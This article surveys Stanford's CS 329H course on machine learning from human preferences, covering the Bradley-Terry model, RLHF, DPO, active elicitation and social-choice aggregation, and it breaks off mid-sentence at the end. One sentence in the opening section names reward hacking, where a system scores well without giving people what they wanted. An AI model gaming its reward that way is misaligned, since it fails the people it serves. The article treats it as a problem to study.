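# Stanford CS 329H: Machine Learning from Human Preferences

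## The course and how its syllabus changed from 2023 to 2026

CS 329H, Machine Learning from Human Preferences, is a graduate computer science course at Stanford University. Sanmi Koyejo, an assistant professor there, first taught it in autumn 2023. It covers how to infer what people want from the choices they make, and how to build systems that act on those preferences. The 2023 edition required a course in machine learning or artificial intelligence and a working knowledge of Python. Stanford's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026), the page for the autumn 2026 edition, also lists probability, statistics, linear algebra and calculus as prerequisites.

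An engineer who trains a machine-learning system usually has to write its goal as a formula for a score that the system maximizes. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula. In *Introduction*, the opening lecture of the first edition, Koyejo (2023) gave the example of defining what it means to be funny. Helpfulness and fairness raise a similar difficulty, since the people affected are best placed to define them. Yet people can often judge a result that they could never have specified. For example, most people who hear two jokes can say which was funnier. Preference learning uses this ability to estimate what people value from their choices, comparisons or ratings.

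Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Stanford's *Glossary*, part of the course's online textbook, divides RLHF into three steps. First, people compare pairs of outputs from a language model and mark the better one. Developers then use those comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any output roughly as the human judges would. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error until its outputs score well. The reward model takes the place of human judges in this last step because people could not read every output produced in training. However, a system can find ways to score well without giving people what they wanted, a failure known as reward hacking. Koyejo raised this problem in the first lecture, along with the tendency of human judges to favour long answers and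 an authoritative tone.

These ideas all predate language models. Economists had long studied how commuters and shoppers choose, and psychologists had long studied how people compare sensations or answer test questions. When the course began, Stanford's stated motivation was that "existing approaches are largely reinvented independently in each subfield". The course was meant to teach the shared foundations in one place.

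### Metric elicitation and the research behind the course

Several years before the course began, Koyejo was working on a smaller problem of the same kind, which was how to choose the measure used to judge a classifier. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, such as scans that show a tumour and scans that don't. Its correct answers are either true positives, such as a tumour correctly flagged, or true negatives, such as a healthy patient correctly cleared. Past a certain point, getting more of one means getting fewer of the other. A doctor who is afraid of missing a tumour will accept false alarms, while someone filtering spam would rather let some junk through than lose a real message. Both have a trade-off in mind, but few people could express theirs as a number.

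In 2019 Gaurush Hiranandani, Shant Boodaghians, Ruta Mehta and Koyejo proposed recovering that number from comparisons. The practitioner looks at two classifiers, says which is better, and moves on to another pair. This is a case of elicitation, the art of choosing questions so that few answers reveal much. Stanford's *Elicitation*, a set of course slides from the June 2026 version of the textbook, presents the method as follows. Let TP be the share of all cases that a classifier C correctly flags, and TN the share that it correctly clears. Suppose that the practitioner's opinion of C is a weighted sum:

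φ(C) = m₁₁ · TP + m₀₀ · TN + m₀

Neither the constant m₀ nor doubling both weights changes which of two classifiers scores higher. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so one can write the pair (m₁₁, m₀₀) as (cos θ, sin θ) and look for a single angle. If both kinds of correct answer have positive value, θ lies between 0, where only true positives count, and π/2, where only true negatives count.

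Each angle has its own best classifier. If η(x) is the probability that case x is positive, flagging the case has an expected value of m₁₁ · η(x), and clearing it has an expected value of m₀₀ · (1 − η(x)). The best rule therefore flags a case whenever η(x) is at least m₀₀ / (m₁₁ + m₀₀). Learning this threshold is equivalent to learning the angle, because each determines the other. For example, a doctor who values one detected tumour as much as four correct all-clears should flag any scan with at least a one-in-five chance of showing a tumour.

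As the threshold moves away from the doctor's ideal in either direction, φ falls and does not rise again. This single peak allows a binary search. In a simple version, the researcher marks three points that cut the current range of angles into quarters and builds the best classifier for each. The doctor compares the first with the second. If the first wins, the peak lies in the lower half of the range. If it loses, the doctor compares the second with the third. If the third wins, the peak lies in the upper half. Otherwise, it lies in the middle half, between the first point and the third. Halving the range therefore takes at most two answers. For the doctor above, the first pair would have thresholds of about 0.29 and 0.5. Both are higher than the ideal of 0.2, so the doctor prefers 0.29, which rules out the upper half of the quarter circle.

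A quarter circle is about 1.57 radians wide, and after k halvings the remaining range is 1.57 / 2ᵏ. Getting below 0.01 radians takes eight halvings, or at most sixteen comparisons, and getting below 0.001 takes eleven halvings. Each tenfold gain in precision takes only three or four more halvings, so the number of queries grows as log(1/error). The slides contrast this with general estimation of two unknown weights, where the number of queries grows as 1/error² and a tenfold gain takes a hundred times as many. The approach also extends to metrics that are ratios of weighted sums, such as the F-score, for which two binary searches are enough. With K classes instead of two, the number of queries grows as K² · log(1/error).

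This arithmetic assumes that the practitioner has a fixed trade-off and answers accordingly. According to Stanford, the search still works when answers contain random errors. Systematic errors are harder to handle. A doctor may choose one classifier after reading two tables of error rates, but prefer the other after working with each for a month. In a 2023 lecture, Koyejo described this "description-experience gap" as a challenge for a related method, in which a machine learns a decision rule by interacting with the person whose preferences the rule should match. For empirical evaluation, the lecture referred students to *Metric Elicitation: Moving from Theory to Practice*, a 2022 workshop paper that Koyejo wrote with Ali, Upadhyay, Hiranandani and Glassman. Studies of this kind are needed to measure how consistently people answer such questions.

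Koyejo's more recent work applies the same tools to AI systems themselves. Koyejo writes on a personal page, *Sanmi Koyejo*, that the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research group is developing "measurement-theoretic foundations" for these systems, including a science of AI evaluation. Much of the theory comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests. A basic psychometric formula, the Rasch model, gives the chance that a person of ability U correctly answers a question of difficulty V as 1 / (1 + e^−(U−V)). An evaluator can treat a language model as the person and a benchmark item as the question. A raw percentage depends on which questions were in the test, but estimating the difficulty of each question lets evaluators place models that answered different questions on one scale.

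The formula also shows which questions are most informative. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the information in that answer is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. A question that a model gets right 95% of the time yields less than a fifth of that maximum. The same principle guides the choice of comparisons in preference learning, and this overlap has led to a second course. A Stanford catalogue entry from May 2026 lists Koyejo as the teacher of CS 321M, AI Measurement Science. Stanford's *Services* list of professional activities for Sang Truong, the teaching fellow for both courses, includes a 2026 competition to predict how AI models will answer unseen benchmarks from information about the models and the items. Prediction is a demanding test of this programme, because an ability score that measures something real should predict answers to questions that weren't used to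 calculate it.

### Three syllabuses

The 2023 course was effectively a seminar. Koyejo's team lectured in three of the nineteen sessions, students presented papers in seven, visitors spoke in eight, and the last was a poster session. The 16 October session was devoted to metric elicitation, with four of Koyejo's papers as the main reading.

In 2024, lectures took up half of the twenty sessions. The syllabus had three themes: preference models; preference measurement and optimization; and values, alignment and human-centred design. The second theme was organized around the distinction between model-based and model-free methods. A model-based method estimates what a person values and then acts on the estimate. The lectures on active learning and elicitation fell into this category. A model-free method looks for a good option directly. One example is the dueling bandit, a procedure that repeatedly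 offers two options and records only which one is preferred. The theme ended with mechanism design, the study of rules that give people no reason to misreport what they want.

The autumn 2026 edition has eighteen sessions, divided into an introduction, five units (foundation, learning, action, inversion and aggregation) and a summary. The table tracks six topics across the three syllabuses.

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
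|---|---|---|---|
| How people choose | One lecture, one student presentation | Two lectures, one student-led discussion | Three sessions |
| Which questions to ask | Student presentations on metric elicitation and active learning | Lectures on active learning and elicitation | Sessions on optimal experimental design and on elicitation for language models |
| Training language models on comparisons | One guest lecture | No session under that name | One session each on RLHF and direct preference optimization |
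| Acting while still learning | One student presentation | Lectures on dueling bandits and Bayesian optimization | Three sessions |
| Choices that mislead | One student presentation, one panel on psychology and marketing | No session under that name | Two sessions |
| Disagreement between people | Two guest lectures on truthfulness and mechanism design | Lectures on social choice and mechanism design | Two sessions |

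The coverage of language models changed the most. In 2023, RLHF for language models came up in the last guest lecture of the term, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, was an optional reading. Each now has a lecture in the middle of the course. Metric elicitation, by contrast, no longer has a session named after it, although its central idea still appears in the lectures on experimental design.

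Some of the newer material covers questions that Koyejo left open in the first lecture of the 2023 course. On a slide of "recurring assumptions", he noted that researchers had done little on human biases, and asked whether biases matter. He made a similar remark about combining many people's preferences in learning applications. He also noted that language applications paid less attention to careful querying than reinforcement learning and active learning did, and asked whether that mattered. The 2026 syllabus has units on inversion (the difficulty of working back from behaviour to what a person wants) and aggregation, and a session on active elicitation for language models.

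The description of the subject also changed. In 2023 Stanford presented human feedback as a way to design reward functions that are hard to specify, and in 2024 it widened this to "human and societal preferences and values". According to the 2026 page, the course covers "mechanisms for optimizing systems that are used by humans", with personalization, finetuning and assistance as the applications. The first two editions aimed to prepare students for research on the topic. The 2026 edition has the more practical aim of teaching them to build, analyse and optimize such systems, which fits a field whose methods companies now use every day.

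The teaching team has been fairly stable. Koyejo was the only instructor for the 2023 edition, with a course assistant, and the slides for the second edition, *CS329H*, are by Koyejo and Truong (2024). The May 2026 catalogue entry lists CS 329H among Koyejo's autumn courses. It most likely refers to the academic year 2025–26, in which case Koyejo also taught the autumn 2025 edition. Truong's teaching list runs from 2023 to 2026. The lead instructor for autumn 2026 is less certain.

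### From lecture notes to a textbook

The textbook began as student work. In 2023, groups of students wrote notes on each session, other students commented on the draft, and the writers revised it. For the metric elicitation class of 16 October, the notes were due on 30 October, the comments a week later and the response a week after that. In autumn 2024, Koyejo used the opening lecture, *Introduction*, to direct the class to a textbook on Truong's Stanford website. The current version, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), traces the book's first versions to the notes from 2023 and 2024 and thanks 25 people for early contributions and feedback.

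Truong, Andreas Haupt and Koyejo wrote it. Haupt brought a background in economics to the project. *Andy Haupt*, a profile from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, mentions an MIT doctorate on the economics of personalization and time at the US Federal Trade Commission. Haupt is also one of the guest lecturers in 2026.

The preface dates from May 2025, but the authors have gone on revising. In the version of August 2026 the book had seven chapters in three parts:

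- **Foundations** (chapter 1) covers models of choice, among them the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in value between two options into the chance that one beats the other.
- **Learning** (chapters 2 to 4) deals with estimating such models from data, choosing which comparisons to collect, and making decisions while preferences are still uncertain.
- **Society** (chapters 5 to 7) takes up disagreement between people and the question of whose preferences should count, and ends with open problems.

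The book suggests four routes through its chapters. Practitioners and teachers of applied courses read chapters 1, 2 and 4. Readers who already know the economics of choice skim chapter 1 and then study chapters 2 and 4. Those with a strong background in machine learning read chapters 2 to 4, and those interested in society and theory read chapters 1, 5 and 6. The first three routes leave out everything on disagreement and fairness. That is hard to reconcile with *Conclusion*, the closing chapter as of May 2026, which calls fairness constraints and participatory design "essential components of responsible system development" rather than add-ons. An engineer on the applied route would learn to fit a preference model and act on it without reaching the chapter on whose preferences went into it. The plan for a ten-week course is more balanced, giving chapters 5 and 6 a week each, though the chapter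 on decisions gets two and a half.

The book's chapter numbers have changed between versions, so a chapter's title and the version's date are safer to cite than its number. In April 2026 the chapters in Stanford's *Teaching Materials* were Foundations, Learning, Elicitation, Decisions, Aggregation and "Whose?", and elicitation was still chapter 3 in August. By November chapter 3 was *Action*, on decisions under uncertainty. The change was incomplete, because the chapter's introduction still referred to elicitation as chapter 3 and its lecture plan numbered the sections from 4.1. The new title matches the third unit of the 2026 course, in which elicitation belongs to the learning unit, so the book may be changing to follow the syllabus. If so, inversion, which in April was a section of the aggregation chapter, could get its own chapter. In June some cross-references still put the Bradley-Terry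 model in chapter 2 and aggregation in chapter 6, one higher than in the contents, probably because the introduction once counted as chapter 1.

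## From a single comparison to a trained language model

Nearly every chapter of the book builds on the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a number for each option from people's choices between pairs of options. Stanford (2026) describes the course as "one subject, assembled from six fields that rarely talk", and this model is the main thing the technical fields share.

### Chess, roast pork and commuter trains

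In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that everything a person judges produces a sensation on an inner scale, which varies a little from one occasion to the next. When comparing two things, the person reports which sensation was stronger. Thurstone assumed the variation followed a normal (bell-curve) distribution, so inconsistent answers could be used to estimate how far apart two things lie on the scale. The more often people reverse a judgement, the closer together the two things must be.

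A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied chess tournaments in which some pairs of players had met more often than others. He gave each player a positive strength u and modeled the chance that player r beats player s as u_r / (u_r + u_s). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model 24 years later, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model.

The textbook's closing chapter wrongly describes the model as "introduced in 1952 for ranking chess players". Zermelo was the one who worked on ranking chess players, while Bradley and Terry came to the model through food testing. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) traces the interest to sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and find it easier to judge a few samples at a time. The 1952 paper's small example concerned roast pork from hogs on three diets. In September of that year, Bradley also gave a talk on taste testing,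 *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation*, to biometricians and horticultural scientists at Cornell. The confusion is understandable, because chess did adopt the model later. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* traces the ratings that Arpad Elo devised for American players in the early 1960s back to Zermelo's formula.

The pork example also showed early on that averaging can hide sharp disagreement between judges. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times. One judge preferred the first diet in one of the ten comparisons that included it, and the other preferred it in seven. Pooling their answers made the three diets look much alike.

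In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to any number of options by assuming that removing some options leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. In 1960 Georg Rasch put people and test questions on the same scale, and evaluators now apply his model to AI benchmarks. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains how Rasch's model leads to Bradley-Terry. If exactly one of two people answers a question correctly, the question's difficulty cancels out, and the probability that it was the first person follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

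In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden made utility depend on measurable features such as price and travel time. The model could then cover options that nobody had yet chosen. Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, gives the example of the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway, for which McFadden predicted demand before construction. (One slide in that lecture credits Luce with the title of McFadden's 1974 paper, "Conditional logit analysis of qualitative choice behavior".)

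The last two steps came from machine learning. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced the list of features with a neural network that learned to score a machine's behaviour from people's comparisons of short clips. They then trained the machine to earn higher scores. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which fits the language model directly to the comparisons.

These steps use the same mathematics, but earlier authors did not always influence later ones. Bradley and Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model independently, and Glickman found no citation of Zermelo in this literature before 1955. This supports Koyejo's original complaint that separate fields kept reinventing the same methods.

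### Where the formula comes from

The course derives the model from random utility. Each option j has a fixed utility V_j. On each occasion, the person perceives each option's utility plus random noise and picks the option with the highest total. The noise is independent across options and has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

Write w_j for e^(V_j). The chance that option k feels worse than some level t is then exp(−w_k · e^(−t)). For j to win, it must land at some level t while k falls below that level. Adding up over all levels gives:

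P(j beats k) = ∫ w_j · e^(−t) · exp(−w_j · e^(−t)) · exp(−w_k · e^(−t)) dt

The last two factors combine into exp(−(w_j + w_k) · e^(−t)), and the integral comes to w_j / (w_j + w_k), which is Zermelo's ratio. Dividing top and bottom by w_j gives the modern form:

P(j beats k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_j − V_k))) = σ(V_j − V_k)

Here σ is the logistic function. A utility gap of 0 gives an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change these probabilities, so only differences between utilities are meaningful.

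Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument for Gumbel noise. If a sensation is the strongest of many small stimuli, its noise is typically Gumbel, which gives the Bradley-Terry model, whereas averaging the stimuli gives normal noise and Thurstone's model. Probably nobody chooses between the models on this ground, since the two fit most data about equally well. Bradley preferred Bradley-Terry, the logistic version, because it was easier to extend. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) adds that people may contradict themselves for reasons other than noise. They may be unable to tell close options apart, or may hold several conflicting utilities at once.

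### What independence costs

With more than two options, the same noise makes each option's share of choices proportional to e^V. The ratio of option j's share to option k's is e^(V_j − V_k), regardless of which other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and economists have a standard example of how it fails.

Suppose that half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus, so the model gives the two options equal utility. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its paint. The model now has three options of equal utility and predicts that a third of commuters will choose each, so the predicted share who drive falls from a half to a third. In reality, the drivers would keep driving, and the bus passengers would split evenly between the two buses, with a quarter of all commuters on each.

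The error comes from treating the noise on each option as independent. Someone who is unusually keen on the blue bus this morning feels the same about the red one, but the model draws a new random number for each. The remedy in Koyejo's lecture is to let the noise on similar options vary together, but the simple formula then no longer holds.

The red bus problem is common in language, because almost any answer can be worded in many ways. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows when this matters. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one type of answer and 40% prefer another. If annotators choose among three answers, two of them of the popular type, the majority splits its choices. Those two answers get 30% each, and the unpopular one wins with 40%. A reward model that assumes IIA will then score the unpopular type higher, by log(4/3), or about 0.29. If annotators instead see one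 answer of each type, the split is 60 to 40 and the reward model gets the order right.

Xu and colleagues then tested this on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotator, instructed to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones otherwise. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests, but one trained on sets of four, with three answers from GPT-4, did worse than guessing. This is because, as in the bus example, the three similar answers split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23% and loses to the single concise answer, which gets 30%.

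The experiment used a single prompt and a simulated annotator, so the damage in a real product could be smaller or larger. But collecting more data would not remove it. Xu and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, both RLHF and DPO can settle on the unpopular type even with unlimited data, if each question offers three or more answers. Developers who ask for a choice from a longer list to get more out of each annotator therefore have reason to be wary of fitting the standard model to the results.

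For ordinary pairs, Xu and colleagues found little harm from RLHF or DPO. Some other methods fail even on these pairs because they use a language model's own log-probability as the reward. If 60% of people prefer an idea with ten possible wordings and 40% prefer an idea with a hundred, such a method learns to make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The popular idea then appears only 13% of the time, because the other has ten times as many wordings. These methods also favour longer messages, which usually allow more wordings.

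### Fitting the scores

Bradley illustrated the fitting procedure with 372 taste comparisons among four versions of a food product. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 tastings, for example, and nobody compared version 3 with version 4. Maximum likelihood chooses the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable, by maximizing the sum of log σ(V_winner − V_loser) over all comparisons.

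The computer starts with equal utilities and improves them step by step. Each comparison changes an option's utility by the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. These adjustments cancel out once every option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With version 1 fixed at 0, versions 2, 3 and 4 have utilities of 1.57, 0.75 and 0.28. Version 3 should therefore beat version 4 about 62% of the time, although no taster compared them directly. If an option has never lost, its utility grows without limit, and the usual fix is a small penalty on large utilities.

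An Elo update is one such step taken after a single game. The winner's rating rises by η(1 − p) and the loser's falls by the same amount, where p is the winner's predicted chance of winning and η sets the step size. A favourite with p = 0.9 gains 0.1η for a win, while an outsider with p = 0.1 gains 0.9η.

### From scores to a language model

A table of scores is enough for four recipes, but a chatbot can write a practically unlimited number of responses. Developers therefore compute the utility from the text with a reward model r(x, y), which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a score. Training maximizes the same sum as in the taste test, with r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) in place of the difference between two table entries.

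RLHF then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it started. The developer keeps a frozen copy, the reference model, and maximizes:

average reward − β · (divergence of the trained model from the reference)

The divergence measures how much the probabilities of responses have changed, and β sets the price of changing them. If π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, the best possible solution is:

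π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and one response has a reward 0.5 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e⁵ (about 148) times what it was under the reference model.

DPO reads this equation backwards. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

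Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so subtracting their rewards cancels the last term. This gives a Bradley-Terry model in which a response's utility is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The developer can then train the language model directly by maximizing the likelihood of the human choices, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

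If β = 0.1 and the log ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one, their utilities are 0.2 and −0.3. The margin is 0.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response is σ(0.5), or 62%. Training continues to widen the gap between the log ratios, which is 5 here and would need to be about 22 for a predicted preference of 90%. Long responses can reach a gap that large through many small changes, because each log ratio is a sum over every word or word fragment in the response.

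The example also shows a weakness of DPO. Log ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5, so DPO can fit the data while making the preferred response less likely than before, as long as the rejected one falls further. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a synthesis of more than fifty papers, lists it, along with excessive length and loss of variety, as a failure that follows predictably from particular design choices. The paper also distinguishes methods that generate new responses during training, as RLHF does, from those that learn from a fixed set, as DPO usually does. RLHF and DPO share an ideal solution, but a fixed set of comparisons may contain nothing about the responses that the trained model ends up favouring.

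### Which comparison to ask for next

Human answers are expensive, so it helps to choose informative questions. The Fisher information in a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one option is preferred to the other. The same formula applies to a test question, with p as the probability of a correct answer. An even comparison carries 0.25 and a 90/10 comparison carries 0.09, so it takes nearly three 90/10 comparisons to provide as much information as an even one.

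Evenness is not enough, however. Two identical responses would split annotators perfectly and teach nobody anything. When utility depends on many features, the course scores a candidate pair by how much the answer would shrink the overall uncertainty, a criterion known as D-optimal design:

gain = log(1 + p(1 − p) · s²)

Here s² is the variance of the current estimate of the utility gap between the two responses. A system might have a precise estimate of how much people care about accuracy but not of how they feel about humour. For that system, an evenly matched pair that differs only in accuracy might have s² = 0.1 and a gain of 0.025. A pair that differs in humour, with predicted odds of 80/20 and s² = 2, has a gain of 0.28, about eleven times as much. After someone compares the humour pair, its s² falls to about 1.5 and repeating the question gains only 0.22, so the method automatically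 moves on to other topics. For identical responses, s² and the gain are both zero.

A language model has billions of parameters, far too many for this calculation. Active DPO simplifies the problem by treating everything below the model's last layer as fixed. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this shortcut to pick the most informative prompts from a large pool. The procedure in Stanford's slides on elicitation runs as follows:

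1. Run both responses in each candidate pair through the model and subtract their last-layer features.
2. Compute the gain for each pair from that difference and the current value of p(1 − p).
3. Ask a person about the pair with the highest gain.
4. Retrain with DPO and repeat.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the same idea to the last layer of a reward model. They recommend combining wide coverage with pairs that differ moderately in reward. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses experimental design to generate the queries themselves.

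According to the slides, choosing comparisons this way can save up to 80% of annotation cost, but they cite no study. For a single unknown utility, saving 80% would require random comparisons to carry a fifth of the maximum information on average, or 0.05, which corresponds to odds of about 95/5. That might be true of an exam full of questions that are far too easy. Two responses from the same chatbot are often much closer in quality, which leaves less to gain, although avoiding repetitive questions could save more.

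The slides also report that 30 chosen comparisons taught a car in a driving simulator to keep its lane and 70 taught it to avoid collisions, but they give no matching counts for random comparisons, so they don't show how much the choosing helped. In another example, robots needed five to ten times fewer demonstrations, but that saving came from pretrained vision models rather than from better questions.

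A test on language models found a more modest benefit. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (2025), which Koyejo co-wrote, presents a method that estimates how much each possible answer to a question would change the model, then weighs the expected change against its variability. With limited preference data, the method beat its baseline by up to 5% in win rate. This doesn't refute the 80% figure, because the test measured better results from the same number of labels, not fewer labels for the same result. But it suggests that 80% is a favourable case and not a saving to plan around. According to the slides, the largest gains should come with fewer than 10,000 labels, varied prompts and a large pool to choose from. The slides also give a theorem under which the error of active DPO shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so halving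 the error takes four times as many labels even with well-chosen questions.

### Acting before the answers are in

A deployed system has to show users something before it has measured everyone's preferences, and what it shows determines what it learns. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for clinical trials in 1933, handles both problems by drawing a random set of utilities from the range that is still plausible and then acting as though the draw were true.

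The book's chapter on action has a small example in which a single number, U, represents a user's taste. After five observations, the estimate of U is about 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Three items have features 0.5, 1.0 and −0.3, and the user's utility for an item is U times its feature. The system draws a value of U from its current distribution and shows the item with the highest utility. A draw of 1.6 gives utilities of 0.80, 1.60 and −0.48, so the system shows item 2. A draw of 0.7 leads to the same choice, but a rare draw of −0.1 leads the system to try item 3.

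Draws below zero occur in fewer than one round in a hundred here, so the system rarely shows item 3, which the user probably dislikes. If the standard deviation were 1.2 instead, item 3 would come up about one time in six. A rule that explored at random would waste rounds on item 1, but this system never shows it because no value of U makes it the best choice.

Fisher information also controls how fast this exploration fades. In the book's approximation, each answer adds p(1 − p), weighted by the item's features, to the precision of the estimate. Informative answers narrow the range of plausible draws, and the system settles on the item it rates highest. An approximation that overstates this precision makes the system settle too early, perhaps on the wrong item. The theoretical guarantees assume that tastes stay fixed. When tastes drift, the system has to discount old answers, as an Elo rating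 with a constant step size does automatically.

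## Disagreement between people, and choices that mislead

The methods described so far treat all answers as if they came from one person. If 60% of annotators prefer a blunt reply and 40% a gentle one, a single Bradley-Terry model represents them as one annotator who picks the blunt reply 60% of the time. The course covers disagreement between annotators in its unit on aggregation, which draws on voting theory.

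Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins every head-to-head majority vote. But B has the highest Borda score, which is an option's average rate of winning against the others. Everyone prefers B to C and 40% prefer it to A, so B scores 0.7, against 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C.

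### Two theorems and two ways around them

Stanford's *Aggregation*, the textbook chapter on the subject, builds on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which concerns rules for turning individual rankings into a group ranking. With three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
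- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two (IIA for voting).

Majority rule fails the first condition. If equal thirds of a population rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a circle, so no ranking fits all three.

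Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem in the 1970s about rules that pick one winner. If such a rule involves no chance and has three or more options, each of which wins under some set of votes, then it is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation, meaning that a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting a preference. Borda voting is not a dictatorship, so it is open to manipulation. In the example, if slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's score drops below 0.6 and A wins.

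Both theorems assume that people may hold any preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on a line and each person has an ideal point, liking options less the further they lie from it on either side. Choosing the median of the reported ideal points then gives no one a reason to lie. With ideal points of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the median is 5. The voter at 9 would like a higher outcome, but reporting a number above 9 leaves the median at 5, and reporting one below 5 lowers it. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a designer can also add fixed "phantom" votes without giving anyone a reason to lie. Two phantoms at 1 would move the outcome from 5 to 4. People may well have single-peaked preferences about the length of a response, but responses that also differ in tone and accuracy can rarely be ordered along one line.

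The textbook also teaches a weaker version of IIA, which lets the group's ranking of x and y depend on how many options each person places between them. The Borda count satisfies this version. *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Maskin, 2024) proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that does so while handling all possible rankings and meeting a few mild conditions, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike.

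Maskin argues for the change on the grounds that the options a person ranks between two others are some evidence of how strongly that person prefers one to the other. In the example, the minority places C between B and A, which suggests a strong preference for B over A. If these people ranked the options B, A, C instead, A's score would rise to 0.8 and A would win, although nobody had changed their mind about A and B. Arrow's condition forbids this, but Maskin considers it reasonable. Inferring intensity this way assumes that the options are interchangeable before anyone votes, which is harder to defend when a language model writes the options and may produce many versions of one of them.

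The two approaches pick different winners here. The example is single-peaked when the options are ordered A, B, C. The majority's ideal point is A and the minority's is B, so the median rule picks A while Borda picks B. Even after getting around Arrow's theorem, we still have to choose between the majority's favourite and a compromise.

### Which response a reward model ranks first

Developers who fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons also make this choice, usually without intending to. At the best fit, an option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, as in the taste test. If every pair comes up equally often, an option's predicted average win rate equals its Borda score. Raising an option's utility raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so the utilities rank the options in the same order as the Borda scores.

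With A fixed at 0, the fitted utilities in the example are 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but only 40% of people prefer B to A. Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct this. Removing C would, because that leaves only the comparison between A and B, which A wins.

Stanford's chapter extends the result to DPO. According to its "DPO-Borda equivalence" theorem, the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model is proportional to the response's Borda score. The proof shows only that the ratios and the Borda scores put responses in the same order, not that they are proportional, because its first-order condition sets each Borda score equal to an average of logistic functions of the log ratios.

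Suppose there are two responses and 80% of people prefer the first. The Borda scores are then 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4. DPO fits the data when β times the log of the relative change in probability equals log 4, so the relative change is 4^(1/β). At β = 1 this is 4, as the theorem predicts, but at β = 0.1 it is 4¹⁰, or about a million. With three responses, proportionality can fail even at β = 1. In the running example, the ratio of B's Borda score to A's is 1.17, but B's probability rises 1.36 times as much as A's at β = 1 and about 21 times as much at β = 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, cite the textbook for the link between DPO and Borda scores but state it more carefully, as holding "up to a monotone transformation".

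The chapter's source notes trace the connection to the DPO paper, but the result about order is older. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell stated it for RLHF in a 2024 paper on hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as an annotator's group. The course listed Laidlaw as a guest lecturer for autumn 2026. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also credits a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues, which compared Borda voting with Zermelo's rankings.

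The textbook warns that the Borda interpretation may not hold in deployed systems. In the example, it fails if annotators never compare B with C, because the fitted model then puts A first and ties the other two, although everyone prefers B to C. An active-learning system could leave out such comparisons by itself, since a pair on which everyone agrees provides little information. The result also depends on who the annotators are. If the A–B comparisons all go to an office where most people share the minority's view, B beats A in those comparisons.

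The textbook also lists a correct Bradley-Terry model as a condition for the equivalence, but Halpern and colleagues prove the equivalence without that assumption. If one Bradley-Terry model described the whole population, the option with the highest utility would win both the Borda count and every majority vote, so the two methods would not conflict.

Their survey describes further complications:

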